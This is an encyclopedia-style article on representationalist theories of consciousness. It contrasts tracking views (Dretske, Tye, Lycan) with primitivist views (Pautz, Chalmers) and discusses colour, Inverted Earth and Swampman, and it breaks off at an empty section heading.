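# Reductive and primitivist representationalism about consciousness

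## What experience represents: the two questions that divide representationalists

Representationalism about consciousness, sometimes called intentionalism, is the view that what an experience represents fixes what it is like to have it. According to Seager and Bourget's *Representationalism About Consciousness*, philosophers had commonly separated the felt side of a mental state, which they thought was not about anything, from the side that is about something, which they thought had no feel. Elizabeth Anscombe, David Armstrong and Jaakko Hintikka broke with this view in the 1960s. In the 1990s Fred Dretske, Michael Tye and William Lycan developed representationalism into a theory on which consciousness is physical. Adam Pautz and David Chalmers also accept representationalism but deny that it makes consciousness physical.

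When a woman looks at a ripe tomato on a table, there is something it is like for her to see its red, its bulge and its shine. This is the phenomenal character of her experience. The experience also has representational content, which is how it presents things as being. It presents something red and round as being on the table, and this may or may not be so. Seager and Bourget think of content as accuracy conditions, or what the world would have to be like for the experience to be correct. If a fever made her hallucinate a tomato exactly like the real one while the table was bare, her experience would be incorrect, but it would have the same content and the same phenomenal character. Representationalists hold that the character would be the same because the content would be the same.

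Pautz (2006), in *Sensory Awareness Is not a Wide Physical Relation*, works with a simple form of the view, which he adopts for convenience and does not think quite right. On this view, to have an experience is to stand in the awareness relation to a cluster of properties. The woman's cluster includes a shade of red, a roundish shape and a position about an arm's length away. These are sensible properties, which include the colours, shapes, sounds, tastes, smells and pain qualities that experience presents. She is aware of them both in the kitchen, where a tomato has them, and in the fever, where nothing does. The cluster fixes the character of the experience, so necessarily, two people who are aware of the same properties have the same type of experience. If the tomato were swapped for an identical-looking one, what it is like for her would stay the same.

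Many authors prefer to say that experience relates us to a proposition, for instance that something red and round is on the table. Pautz (2020), in *Representationalism About Consciousness*, sees no big difference between the two formulations. Differing uses of "phenomenal character" do cause trouble. Dretske and Tye sometimes use it, or "qualia", for the redness of the tomato, which is how Tye can write that phenomenal character is in the world. Chalmers (2004), in *The Representational Character of Experience*, applies "phenomenal properties" only to properties of subjects and their mental states, and regards the disagreement as merely terminological. On his usage, the phenomenal property is what it is like for the woman to be aware of redness, while redness itself is a property of the tomato, if of anything.

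"Awareness" is also a term of art. In the 2020 chapter, Pautz characterizes this relation by three conditions. Having an experience with a certain character consists in standing in the relation to certain properties. Anyone who stands in it to a property thereby gains the capacity to have beliefs about that property and to know what it is like. And one can stand in it to a property that nothing nearby has. On this formulation, representationalism is the claim that exactly one relation meets all three conditions.

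The definition leaves the nature of the relation open, but it excludes some candidates, since one can represent redness without experiencing it. *Tracking representationalism* (Bourget and Mendelovici 2013) compares seeing pure red with thinking about it, having a standing belief about it, and registering it unconsciously at an early stage of visual processing. All four states arguably represent the same colour, but only seeing it involves an experience of red. For this reason almost all representationalists hold what Chalmers calls impure representationalism, on which phenomenal character is a matter of representing a content in a particular manner. The awareness relation must therefore include that manner, whatever it is.

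### Reduced or primitive

Pautz observed in 2006 that once experience has this relational form, the problem of finding a place for it in the physical world splits into two questions. What is the awareness relation that the woman bears to red? And what is the red that she is aware of? Answering one question does not answer the other. If redness turned out to be a way of reflecting light, we would still want to know how anyone is aware of it, and how a feverish person can be aware of it over a bare table.

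In this debate, reducing the relation or the properties means identifying them with something physical, as chemists identified water with H2O. "Physical" here covers causal, functional and biological matters as well as those of physics. A reductionist need not say that the identity is obvious from the experience. On Tye's view, for example, the tomato's redness is a reflectance, the proportion of incoming light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. The tomato does not look to the woman as if it has a reflectance, but Tye holds that she is aware of the reflectance without being aware of it as a reflectance.

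A relation or property is primitive if no identity of this kind holds, though it may still depend on physical things. Pautz thinks that which properties the woman is aware of depends on her brain state, but he denies that her awareness of them is identical to any physical relation between her and them.

Each question has two possible answers, which gives four combinations.

| | Sensible properties physical | Sensible properties primitive |
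|---|---|---|
| **Awareness relation physical** | Dretske, Tye, Lycan | None of the five |
| **Awareness relation primitive** | Chalmers in 2004, approximately | Pautz; Chalmers in later work |

Dretske, Tye and Lycan reduce both. For them, awareness is a kind of tracking, a physical relation that links an internal state to a property through causal covariation or biological function. The properties tracked are physical too, such as reflectances, chemical properties and bodily disturbances. Lycan's view fits the simple form less well because, as Bourget and Mendelovici report, he lets content determine character only within a single sense. Seeing the tomato's roundness and feeling it could therefore differ in character even if their content were the same. In effect, he posits a separate awareness relation for each sense.

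Pautz reduces neither. He also holds that nothing has the primitive colours. On his view, these colours exist, since we are aware of them, but neither a tomato nor an experience of one is red in this sense.

Chalmers is harder to place. In 2004 he analysed visual experience as phenomenally representing a content, and he saw no good argument that a functional description could replace the word "phenomenally". He complained that Dretske and Tye spend most of their effort arguing for representationalism and very little on this further step. He was therefore a non-reductionist about the relation, but he was more conservative about the properties. He allowed that the woman's experience attributes an ordinary intrinsic property to the tomato, perhaps a reflectance. On his account, the character of her experience goes with the way it picks out that property, roughly as whichever property normally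 causes experiences of this sort. So two people could have the same experience while representing different reflectances, which the simple form forbids. He thought at the time that primitive colours would make every colour experience illusory, and called this "a high price to pay". His later work included primitive "Edenic" properties in the content of experience, and this later view groups him with Pautz.

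The columns of the table also group together different views. Chalmers describes projectivists, who hold that experience attributes to the tomato qualities that belong to the experience itself or to the visual field. He also describes dispositionalists, who hold that colour experience attributes to objects powers to cause experiences in perceivers. Such a power is a response-dependent property, one that an object has by virtue of the responses it causes. Whether it counts as physical depends on one's account of the responses. Sydney Shoemaker, the best-known defender of the dispositional view, identifies the phenomenal properties of those responses with neurophysiological ones, and so is a reductionist.

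### The mixed positions

One could try to reduce only the awareness relation, treating it as a tracking relation while taking redness to be primitive. Seager and Bourget point out that externalist theories explain the representation of a property by a relation to that property in the actual world, which requires some experiences to be accurate. There would then have to be tomatoes with a primitive redness in addition to their reflectance. This view is coherent, but it gives up most of what made reduction attractive, because a physical account of awareness would still leave a range of non-physical qualities for us to be aware of.

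Pautz discusses the opposite combination, a primitive relation to physical colours, at more length. He grants that it is consistent but thinks it is badly motivated, because someone who already accepts that awareness can't be reduced has little reason to insist on reducing colours. He also thinks it leaves brute facts, since nothing explains why one brain state makes a person aware of one reflectance and a different brain state makes her aware of another.

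His most interesting objection is that if hues are reflectances, our beliefs about colour are true only by luck, and so are arguably not knowledge. Suppose, as he argues on other grounds, that the wiring of the brain helps to determine which colour a person sees. Natural selection did not settle every detail of that wiring, so humans could easily have evolved to see ripe tomatoes as some other hue. If hues are reflectances, they would then have represented tomatoes as having a reflectance that tomatoes lack.

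Primitivists about colour can avoid the fluke in two ways. They can say that an object has a given primitive colour if it normally produces experiences of that colour, in which case both we and our differently wired counterparts see tomatoes correctly. Or they can say, with Pautz, that nothing has any primitive colour and that everyone's colour experience is mistaken. Not every reader will prefer universal error to a lucky truth, and Pautz concedes that primitivism may have to accept the brute facts as well. The argument also won't persuade anyone who denies that internal wiring influences colour experience in this way.

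### Internalism and externalism

That denial leads to a different dispute, whose sides don't quite match the divisions in the table. Phenomenal internalism is the thesis that intrinsic duplicates, people alike from the skin inwards, have the same experiences. Phenomenal externalism is the thesis that two such people could have different experiences because of differences in their surroundings or history. In the 2020 chapter, Pautz uses the extreme case of a brain that has always been alone in empty space and happens to go through the same states as yours. If its states instead match those of the woman's brain, internalism implies that it has an experience as of a ripe tomato whenever she does. On the tracking view, it is aware of no colours and feels no pain, because its states have no history of indicating anything.

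Chalmers presents the choice as an inconsistent triad, three claims that each have some appeal but cannot all be true: phenomenal properties are equivalent to representational properties, duplicates must share their phenomenal properties, and duplicates can differ in their representational properties. Dretske, Tye and Lycan reject the claim that duplicates must share their phenomenal properties. Chalmers keeps it, and replies that only some representation depends on the surroundings. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had argued that what a person's thoughts about water are about depends on which liquid is in the local lakes, and Chalmers accepts this for many thoughts but sees no reason to extend it to all representation.

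Reductionists tend to be externalists because the best-developed physical accounts of representation appeal to causes or to evolutionary history, and duplicates can differ in both. But reductionism does not entail externalism. Bourget and Mendelovici note that Frank Jackson combines representationalism with something like a tracking theory on which duplicates always represent alike.

The choice of theory also matters for artificial systems. If awareness is tracking, then on Pautz's account of that view, any creature that indicates the tomato's reflectance in the right way is aware of the same red, whatever its internal processing, and a machine could in principle be such a creature. If internal processing helps determine which colour is experienced, or if awareness is not a physical relation at all, then knowing what a machine tracks is not enough to tell us which colour it sees, or whether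 it sees any.

Opponents of the tracking view can argue against it without accepting internalism in full. Pautz's 2006 argument starts from the weaker thesis that processing inside the brain plays some role in fixing phenomenal character. This thesis, called internal dependence, is compatible with the view that duplicates in different surroundings might have different experiences. But it excludes a theory on which two people whose brains respond quite differently to the same tomato must see the same red simply because their brain states track the same reflectance.

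## How the tracking view reduces experience to physical relations

The tracking view tries to show in two steps that consciousness is physical. As Bourget and Mendelovici describe it, the first step explains an experience in terms of what it represents and the manner in which it represents it, and the second explains representation in terms of tracking. The reduction needs the second step because the first only explains one mental phenomenon in terms of another. It also needs the first, since an account of tracking alone would describe how brains register the world without explaining why there is something it is like to do so.

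Lycan's *The Representational Theory of Qualia* uses after-images to show what a physicalist gains from the first step. After a red flash bulb goes off, a man sees a green after-image, though nothing in front of him or in his brain is green. On Lycan's account, the experience wrongly represents a green blob at a certain spot in the room. Greenness is a property that the man represents, so there doesn't have to be a green object, physical or mental. Bertrand Russell would have said that the man sees a green sense-datum, an immaterial object that a physicalist can't accept. Lycan also argues that nothing intrinsic to the brain constitutes the difference between experiencing red and experiencing green, so the obvious candidate is the difference between representing red and representing green. Internalists won't accept his premise, since the brain does respond differently to red things and green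 things.

### From the tomato to the experience

Suppose the woman is looking at her tomato in daylight. Its surface is round and reflects more of the long-wavelength light than of the rest. The reflected light stimulates the three types of cone on her retina to different degrees, and their signals put her visual system into a certain state. Under normal conditions, this state occurs because something round, with that reflectance, is at that distance and in that direction from her. The state leads her to believe that a ripe tomato is there, to curve her fingers as she reaches for it, and to put it with the other ripe ones. On the tracking view, having the experience just is being in some internal state that has these connections.

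In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Pautz states this claim as an identity between two relations. For a subject *x* to be aware of a property *y* is for *x* to be in an inner state that realizes an experience and that an instance of *y* would cause in biologically normal conditions. Following Tye, he takes conditions to be normal when the senses are working as evolution designed them to, in the sort of environment it designed them for. The word "would" lets the identity also cover the woman's fever, when no tomato is causing her state but a tomato would cause it in normal conditions.

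Her neurons matter on this account only because they carry the content. A brain-based identity theorist would say that the smell of peppermint is a pattern of firing in the olfactory system, whereas a tracking theorist would look for its nature in the chemical property that the pattern tracks. In a passage that Pautz quotes, Tye says of the brain's detailed functioning, "that is not where phenomenal character is to be found".

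But the tomato is only one cause of the woman's visual state. Its surface causes an image on her retina, which in turn causes the state, yet she sees the tomato and not the image. Hill (2022), in *Perceptual Experience*, uses an example of this kind to argue that carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it. If a state carries information about whatever causes it, a visual state carries information about the retinal image as well as the object. The same is true if we define information by probability, because a state that makes the object's presence likely also makes the image's presence likely. Hill adds that perception can be mistaken, whereas a theory based only on information doesn't allow for mistakes.

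Pautz's formula allows for mistakes, but as it stands it doesn't rule out the retinal image, which would also cause the state in normal conditions. Tracking theorists need a way to single out the tomato's surface, and they disagree about which tracking relation does this best.

Tracking is also not enough for experience, since the brain can register red unconsciously. Dretske and Tye therefore add an access condition, which requires the state to be available to guide belief, desire and action. Ned Block objects that people with blindsight seem to have unconscious states that meet this condition. They respond to things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing.

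### Which physical properties colours, sounds and pains are

If awareness is tracking, then the sensible properties must be ones that a brain state can track. Pautz gives the usual identifications, in which colours are reflectance properties, sounds are properties of sound waves, tastes and smells are chemical properties, and pains are types of bodily disturbance. Shapes need no such identification, because being round already means having edges roughly equidistant from a common point.

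The tracking view must explain the internal structure of colours as well as pair each colour with a reflectance. Orange is a binary hue, which means it looks like a mixture of other hues, in this case red and yellow. One shade of red is unitary, which means it looks unmixed. Tye explains this difference with four "hue-magnitudes": reddishness, greenishness, yellowishness and bluishness. In Pautz's much simplified version, L, M and S are the amounts of long-, medium- and short-wavelength light that a surface normally reflects. The surface is reddish if L > M and yellowish if L + M > S. An orange surface meets both conditions, so its colour is a conjunction of two reflectance properties. Unitary colours are not conjunctions of this kind. Tye's actual magnitudes are more complicated, but they are also properties of the surface, and the definition of a mixed colour doesn't mention anyone's experience.

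Pain is harder for the tracking view to explain. According to Bourget and Mendelovici, Tye holds that a stabbing pain represents sudden damage at a well-defined place in the body, while an ache represents internal damage at a vaguely defined place. Both also represent the damage as bad. Bourget and Mendelovici object that damage, which the nervous system plausibly tracks, doesn't seem to capture what hurting is like. They think badness does capture part of what it is like, but that it is unclear how anything could track badness.

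They see the same mismatch elsewhere. The red that the woman experiences seems nothing like a disposition to reflect light, and the sound of a harp seems nothing like a pressure wave. Tracking theorists can reply that we represent a single property in two ways, which makes it seem like two properties, just as water is a collection of molecules but doesn't seem like one. But we can explain the difference in the water case by how water appears to us. This is harder to do with redness, because the redness that tracking theorists identify with a reflectance is itself the quality that appears to us.

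Lycan argues that colours must be objective. If redness were only a power to cause experiences of red, and an experience of red were only one that represents redness, the definitions would be circular. He therefore adopts David Armstrong's "disjunctive realism", on which red is a physical property of objects, though different surfaces may have it because of quite different physical conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) notes that a representationalist could also avoid the circularity by saying that physical objects have no colours at all. A tracking theorist can't say this, because a property that nothing has never causes a brain state. On the tracking view, tomatoes must be red independently of how we experience them.

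### The argument from spatial experience

Many tracking theorists argue from transparency, the observation that when we attend to our experiences we find only qualities of the things experienced. Pautz thinks that hallucination makes this observation doubtful, and he offers his opponents an argument with a more modest starting point. Pautz, in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, calls it the best argument for externalist theories of consciousness, although he rejects those theories. It runs as follows:

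1. Necessarily, anyone who has the woman's tomato experience is aware of roundness.
2. The best explanation of how anyone is aware of roundness is that they are in a state that tracks round things.
3. So having the experience depends on tracking round things, and not only on the subject's intrinsic state.
4. Awareness of colours, sounds and smells works in the same way as awareness of shapes.

Pautz supports the opening claim by contrasting the experience with a sentence. The words "a round thing is present" could have meant that a triangular thing is present, or meant nothing. But it seems impossible for someone to have exactly the woman's experience while having an experience as of a triangle moving to the right. The experience would also enable anyone capable of thought to form the thought that something is *that* way, which is true only if something is round. Even Block, who rejects representationalism,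 allows that some visual experiences are tied to particular shapes by their nature.

An internalist might answer that a brain alone in space could have the tomato experience without being aware of any shape, much as a person can be depressed about nothing in particular. Pautz replies that it would then be hard to explain why the brain's experience is mistaken, since an experience that presents nothing can't present things wrongly.

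Another of Pautz's test cases is harder for the tracking theorist. On a planet where tomatoes are ellipsoid, the inhabitants' wiring gives them the same experience when they look at a tomato that we have when we look at a round one. Pautz thinks it reasonable to say that they suffer from a mild illusion of shape. This fits the claim that the experience always presents something round, but the tracking theorist cannot accept the case as described. If ellipsoid things normally cause the inhabitants' visual state, then on the tracking view that state tracks an ellipsoid shape, so they see their tomatoes correctly and their experience differs from ours.

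The case for premise 2 is that the alternative looks arbitrary. If a pattern of firing alone made a brain aware of roundness, it would be hard to see why, since with different connections the same pattern could have responded to triangles or to patterns of bits in a computer. The tracking theorist can explain why the brain is aware of roundness, because on this view the physical basis of the awareness is a state linked to round things. Shape is also a good place to start because nearly all philosophers accept that some things are round, even though philosophers since Galileo have doubted whether tomatoes have the redness that we see.

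Chalmers is an exception because he thinks, partly on the basis of relativity and some interpretations of quantum mechanics, that nothing in our world has the roundness we experience. If he is right, there is no such roundness to track. Pautz doesn't endorse this view, but he thinks it may be correct. He also stresses that the strength of an inference to the best explanation depends on how weak the rival explanations are. He offers the rival view that brain states ground a primitive awareness of shapes, but admits that it seems arbitrary which brain state goes with which shape.

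The tracking view has an advantage on this point. Because it identifies awareness with a physical relation, it also explains why people who are alike in every physical respect, including their surroundings, have the same experiences. It explains why the woman is aware of roundness rather than squareness, but not why tracking any shape should be like something for her.

The step from shapes to colours rests on uniformity, the idea that experiences of both should be explained in the same way. The tomato's red seems to fill a round area, and would do so even in a hallucination. If one state tracks the reflectance and the shape together, that would explain why they appear together. But Pautz uses uniformity to argue for the opposite view. He thinks brain processing explains similarities among experienced colours and smells better than the tracked properties do, and concludes that the simplest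 view is that internal states determine the experience of shape as well. So uniformity can't settle the matter until we know which account of colour is right. One could treat shape and colour differently, but would then have to explain how a shape that the brain tracks and a colour that the brain determines appear in the same place.

### Why duplicates can differ

The tracking view leads almost directly to phenomenal externalism. If having an experience consists in tracking certain properties, and what a state tracks depends on the subject's surroundings or history, then intrinsic duplicates with different surroundings or histories can have different experiences.

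Pautz illustrates this with a version of Block's Inverted Earth thought experiment. Harold is on Earth, looking at the blue sky. On another planet, the sky is yellow, but because of unusual lighting, yellow things there have always sent to the eye the same light that blue things send on Earth. Twin Harold, who belongs to a species just like ours that evolved there, is looking at his own sky. His retina and brain are in the same state as Harold's. But that state has the function of tracking blue in Harold and yellow in Twin Harold, so on the tracking view Harold experiences blue and Twin Harold experiences yellow. If tracking requires an evolutionary history, a duplicate of Harold that formed by chance in a swamp would have no visual experience.

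Many philosophers take this as a refutation, and Dretske and Tye grant that it is counterintuitive. They answer that we have had similar intuitions that turned out to be wrong. We might have assumed that any exact duplicate of a heart is a heart, but they say that a lump of tissue that formed by chance isn't one, because it lacks the right history. Someone could reply that we change our minds about hearts after a moment's thought, whereas the intuition about experience persists.

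Pautz thinks that Dretske and Tye concede too much. Euclid held that we see by means of rays that leave the eye. On that theory, the difference between seeing something round and seeing something square could lie wholly in what the rays touch, so duplicates could have different experiences. The theory is false but not absurd. Pautz suspects that philosophers who find internalism obvious do so because they have learned from science that every change in experience comes with a change in the brain. In ordinary life, however, every such change also comes with a change in what the brain tracks, so the correlation favours neither side. This removes an objection to externalism but gives no reason to believe it, and Pautz himself is an internalist on other, empirical grounds.

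### Where Dretske, Tye, Lycan and Hill differ

Dretske holds that a state represents a property if evolution gave it the function of indicating that property. In 2000 Tye appealed instead to what would cause the state in optimal conditions, but by 2012 he had adopted a historical theory similar to Dretske's. Lycan favours an evolutionary approach without settling on a version. Hill also explains content by function, and holds that there are several kinds of representation.

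They also differ over what makes a representation an experience. Besides access, Dretske and Tye require that the content be nonconceptual. Bourget and Mendelovici report that for Dretske this means the representation is innate. Tye's remarks suggest that it has to do with whether a representation enables us to pick out the same property again. The woman, for example, may be unable to pick out the tomato's exact shade tomorrow. Lycan appeals to functional roles but doesn't specify them. Hill defends a "categorical base" theory of perceptual consciousness. A categorical base is the standing condition that underlies a disposition, as the structure of glass underlies its fragility.

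According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske and Tye think the sensible properties are all there is to the phenomenal character of a sensory state, while Lycan thinks there is more to it. So when Lycan argues that duplicates can differ, he is talking about the qualities they experience, not about everything it is like to experience them.

A case from Christopher Peacocke shows that they can also disagree about what we are aware of. Two trees of the same size stand at different distances. They look the same size, but the nearer one takes up more of the view. Lycan posits two layers of content, one representing objects in three-dimensional space and the other representing flat coloured shapes. Tye says that the nearer tree looks larger *from here*. Hill distinguishes objective properties from appearance properties, such as apparent size. Tye's proposal suits a tracking theory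 well. How large a tree is from a given place depends on where the viewer stands, not on how she responds, and a state of her brain could track it.

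## Covariation or biological function: choosing the tracking relation

A tracking theorist has to say which physical relation between the woman's visual state and the tomato's colour amounts to her being aware of red. The simplest proposal, which Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Nobody holds this view, but the serious proposals are designed to avoid its problem. Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Naturalizing intentionality*, illustrate the problem with the mental representation we use to think about horses. Horses cause it, but so do cows on dark nights, so on the crude theory it represents horses-or-cows-on-dark-nights. Someone who takes a cow for a horse on a dark night would then be right.

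Colour raises the same difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Let S be the state of the woman's visual system that goes with the tomato's red. A white ball under a red lamp might also put her in S. On the crude theory, S would then represent being red or being white under a red lamp, so she would see the ball correctly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* connects this kind of trouble with natural meaning, the sense in which smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire. Smoke means fire in this sense only if there is a fire, so natural meaning cannot be false. But people can misperceive things, and we need such errors to explain why some of their actions fail. If the woman reaches for a ripe tomato and picks up a white ball, she does so because she misperceived the ball. A tracking relation must therefore allow S to occur when nothing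 red is there and still represent red.

### Four definitions

Fodor and Ruth Millikan offered their definitions as accounts of mental representation in general, while Tye and Dretske used theirs in theories of experience. Bourget and Mendelovici quote or summarize Tye's and Dretske's definitions, and Mendelovici and Bourget give simplified versions of Fodor's and Millikan's.

- Tye (2000): a state of a creature represents that P if and only if, were optimal conditions to obtain, the state would occur in the creature when and only when P was the case, and would occur because P was the case.
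- Dretske (1995): a state represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating that property. In experience, the function comes from evolution.
- Millikan (1984): a state represents whatever condition must be in place for the system that uses the state, its "consumer", to perform its proper function. A system's proper function is whatever it did in the creature's ancestors that led natural selection to favour it.
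- Fodor (1987): a state represents Cs if and only if Cs cause it and, for any other things Ds that cause it, the connection from Ds to the state asymmetrically depends on the connection from Cs. This means that if Cs stopped causing the state, Ds would stop too, but Cs would go on causing it if Ds stopped.

On Tye's definition, S represents red because in good conditions S would occur when, and because, something red was in front of the woman. Conditions under the lamp are not good, so the ball looks red to her and she is mistaken.

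On Dretske's definition, she is mistaken because S has a function that it fails to perform. A gas gauge stuck at "full" misrepresents an empty tank because its function is to indicate how much fuel there is. Similarly, S has the function of indicating red because states like it indicated red in her ancestors, and this helped them. Hill thinks that perceptual states have a normative or nearly normative status that no purely descriptive account can capture. The appeal to function is an attempt to derive this status from natural history.

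On Millikan's definition, what S represents depends on which system uses it. The system that closes the woman's hand needs something round to be there, which is the result the tracking theorist wants. But the system that picks out food needs the thing to be ripe, and its redness matters only as a sign of ripeness. So S might represent ripe food rather than red. The tracking theorist could answer that many other systems use S too, for instance to sort things or follow one thing among others, and that the surface's reflectance is the only condition they all need. That may be true, but we would have to establish it for each colour.

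Fodor would say that the ball causes S only because red things do. If the woman's visual system stopped responding to red surfaces, it would also stop responding to white surfaces that send the eye similar light. But if every red lamp burned out, tomatoes in daylight would still put her in S.

### Which conditions are optimal

Tye's definition depends on what "optimal" means. Defining optimal conditions as those that lead to correct experiences would be circular. An experience is correct when things are as it represents them, so we would already need to know what S represents to know which conditions were optimal.

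Byrne (2002), in *Tye on Color and the Explanatory Gap*, considers a close relative of this proposal. Someone who believes that tomatoes are red could say that looking at a ripe tomato in north daylight from three feet is a good way of viewing it if and only if the tomato looks red and is red. Byrne calls this unhelpful. C. L. Hardin, whom he is answering, wanted an independent test, comparable to laying a ruler along lines that look unequal. A philosopher who only defends the reality of colour might refuse to supply such a test. Tye is less free to refuse, because his definition is supposed to explain in physical terms what it is for S to represent red.

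He could instead list the conditions: daylight, a distance of a few feet, and rested eyes. But he would then have to justify that list. Hardin noted that for any observer and any light, there are pairs of samples that match in that light but not in another. If both samples cause S in light A but only one does in light B, then which reflectances S tracks depends on whether A or B counts as optimal. He therefore needs a reason for choosing daylight other than that we see colours correctly in it.

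One way to avoid the circle is to define optimal conditions statistically, as the ones the creature usually meets. This definition mentions neither correctness nor function. Another way is to define them as the biologically normal conditions, the ones the senses evolved to work in. This also avoids mentioning correctness, but it brings in function, and with it history. Pautz observes that all the standard theories of representation, including those that appeal to optimal conditions, use facts about the past or the future to settle what a state tracks in the present. The statistical definition also has consequences, which appear when someone's usual conditions change.

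### The surface, the light and the retina

Even in ideal conditions, S has several causes, including the tomato's surface, the light and the retinal image. Hill adds that on a causal account a state also carries information about the causes of its causes, so S would carry information about the ripening that turned the tomato red. The problem of saying which of these causes S represents is sometimes called the distance problem.

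Colour constancy gives Tye part of an answer. As Byrne explains, the apparent colour of a surface changes little over a wide range of lighting, although the light that reaches the eye changes much more. The tomato may cause S through quite different retinal patterns at noon and in late afternoon. So no single pattern occurs when and only when S does, whereas the tomato's reflectance stays the same all day.

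However, S still covaries with the long disjunction of patterns that red surfaces produce in one light or another. Tye can't reject this candidate just because its members are so varied. Tomatoes, strawberries and raspberries all differ in reflectance, so by his own account red is a type that includes many reflectances. He also grants that human interests pick out the type.

Fodor's definition does worse. Red things cause S only by way of the retina, so if retinal patterns stopped causing S, tomatoes would stop causing it too. But if the lighting changed so that tomatoes no longer produced those patterns, the patterns would still cause S. The connection from tomatoes to S therefore depends asymmetrically on the connection from retinal patterns to S, so the definition implies that S represents something in the eye. Mendelovici and Bourget list several authors who raised this objection in the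 1990s, including Fodor.

Dretske can say that responding to retinal images helped the woman's ancestors only because the images occurred when fruit was present. This brings him close to Millikan, whose definition most easily rules out the image as what the experience represents, since a hand can't pick up a tomato if there is only an image of one. But if the experience represents whatever helped her ancestors, it is hard to explain why it represents the tomato's surface colour rather than its food value.

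Hill compares perception with a painting, which represents a tree but not the tree's causes and effects. The comparison shows that representation can be selective, but it doesn't explain how a brain state can represent selectively. A painting's subject depends partly on what painters and viewers intend, and a causal theory of content can't appeal to intentions without assuming what it is meant to explain.

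### Inverted Earth and Swampman

Two thought experiments distinguish the definitions further. The story of Harold and Twin Harold compares members of two species that evolved under different skies. Block's original story follows a single traveller, a woman from Earth. On Inverted Earth the sky is yellow, grass is red and ripe tomatoes are green, though the inhabitants call the sky "blue" and their tomatoes "red". One night, scientists drug the woman, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes, change her skin pigment and leave her on Inverted Earth in place of her counterpart. The lenses cancel the inversion, so she notices no difference when she wakes up. The local tomatoes put her in S, and they continue to do so for the rest of her life.

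Donald Davidson introduced Swampman in 1987 for another purpose. In his story, lightning strikes a swamp, and by chance the chemicals there form Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. Swampman has no parents, no species and no past. Suppose that he duplicates the woman as she looks at a ripe tomato on Earth, and there is a ripe tomato in front of him too.

Applied to S, the definitions seem to give these results:

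| | Traveller, years later, before a green tomato | Swampman, before a red tomato |
|---|---|---|
| **Tye, if "optimal" means "usual"** | S represents green | S represents red, once he has usual conditions |
| **Tye, if "optimal" means "as designed"** | S represents red | S represents nothing |
| **Dretske** | S represents red | S represents nothing |
| **Millikan** | S represents what it did on Earth | S represents nothing |
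| **Fodor, setting aside the retina** | S represents green | S represents red |

No row gives both verdicts that most philosophers want, namely that tomatoes still look red to the traveller and that Swampman sees red. Bourget and Mendelovici therefore regard the two cases as a dilemma.

The traveller may be a counterexample to the statistical reading. If S comes to represent green, then on the tracking view tomatoes will look green to her. Lycan and Tye both replied that she wouldn't notice the change, because the contents of her memories would change too, and she would seem to remember that tomatoes had always looked green. Block objected that this assumes about memory what he was disputing about experience. Bartlett, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, argues that even if the reply is fair, it shows at most that her failure to notice a change doesn't prove that her experience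 stayed the same. We would still need a reason to think it had changed, and he finds none apart from the theory itself.

In support, Bartlett points out that Gilbert Harman invented Inverted Earth in 1982 to make externalism about experience attractive, much as Putnam had used Twin Earth for thought. Twin Earth works because many people come to agree that the twins think about different liquids. But very few people, even among externalists about thought, agree that the traveller's tomatoes change colour.

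Tye gave up the pure covariation view for another reason. If the look of the sky shifts from blue to yellow, it must look some way to the traveller in between, and Tye could not say how. The question did not trouble Lycan. Bain (2007) argues in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases* that externalists can overcome the problems whether or not they say that inverting lenses eventually change what a person's colour experiences represent.

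Appealing to biological function resolves the traveller's case. Evolution gave S its function on Earth, and leaving Earth doesn't change that function, so tomatoes will always look red to her and she will be wrong about their colour. But the appeal doesn't help with Harold and Twin Harold, because their states acquired different functions.

The Swampman case favors covariation over biological function, because he has no evolutionary past. Jesse Prinz tried to accommodate him with a kind of covariation that doesn't depend on history. As Artiga (2012) reports, Prinz held that things of a certain kind covary in the relevant way with a concept when, other things being equal, they cause it in all nearby possible worlds where the person has the concept. His proposal was about concepts, but one could try applying it to S. Swampman has never seen a tomato before, but red things would cause S in him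 in worlds much like ours. The account now depends on which worlds count as nearby, as the earlier one depended on which conditions count as optimal. In the worlds nearest to the traveller's, she still has her lenses in, so S would seem to represent green in her, which is the first horn of the dilemma again.

Tye's 2000 book combined the two approaches in what Bartlett calls a mixed covariation-etiological theory, one that appeals partly to causal origins. Bourget and Mendelovici find this theory implausibly ad hoc. In a simple mixed theory, design determines what experiences represent in creatures that have a design, and current covariation determines it in those that don't. Oddly, this also implies that if the scientists took both the woman and Swampman to Inverted Earth, the look of the sky would gradually change for him but not for her, even though the two were internally the same.

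### Tye's change of mind

Pautz says Tye switched to a historical theory in 2012. Tye explained it in an interview with Marshall, *thinking fish zombie caterpillars*, where he compared the senses to instruments. When a speedometer's pointer is at 60, it represents that the car is going 60 miles an hour because its makers designed it to, and it would still do so if someone used it for another purpose. Tye held that evolution likewise designed S to track a certain colour. He now agreed with Dretske, who had accepted in 1995 that Swampman has no experiences.

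The view has serious drawbacks. It implies that if Swampman puts his hand on a hot stove, he pulls it away and screams but feels nothing. Tye follows Millikan in holding that Swampman has no eyes either, since an eye is an organ with a certain kind of ancestry. Swampman therefore doesn't see and, if the same is true of legs, doesn't walk. Tye told Marshall that this is less shocking than it sounds, because something just like an eye can be as useful as an eye, and something just like a human can be as lovable and as worthy of a place in our moral scheme. His point about eyes is fair, but his point about morality is harder to accept, since a creature's ability to suffer is one of the main reasons for giving it a place in that scheme.

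If having an experience consists partly in facts about the subject's remote ancestors, Bourget and Mendelovici argue, it can't be an immediate cause of behavior. Yet when the woman sees a tomato in her refrigerator and reaches for it, we would ordinarily say that her experience helped to move her arm. Swampman illustrates the problem, because his arm moves in the same way without any experience. Dretske grants this but gives experience a different explanatory role. S's function of tracking red might explain why S tends to occur when red things are around. The objection applies to any view on which experience depends on things outside the body, not only historical ones.

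Tye's later work moved further from the original programme. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, he came to think that a basic element of consciousness belongs to the smallest physical things. On this view, larger wholes acquire that element only when they are representations poised to affect thought and action. Representation therefore still has a role in his theory, but it no longer explains consciousness entirely in other terms.

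### Whether experience is obviously intrinsic

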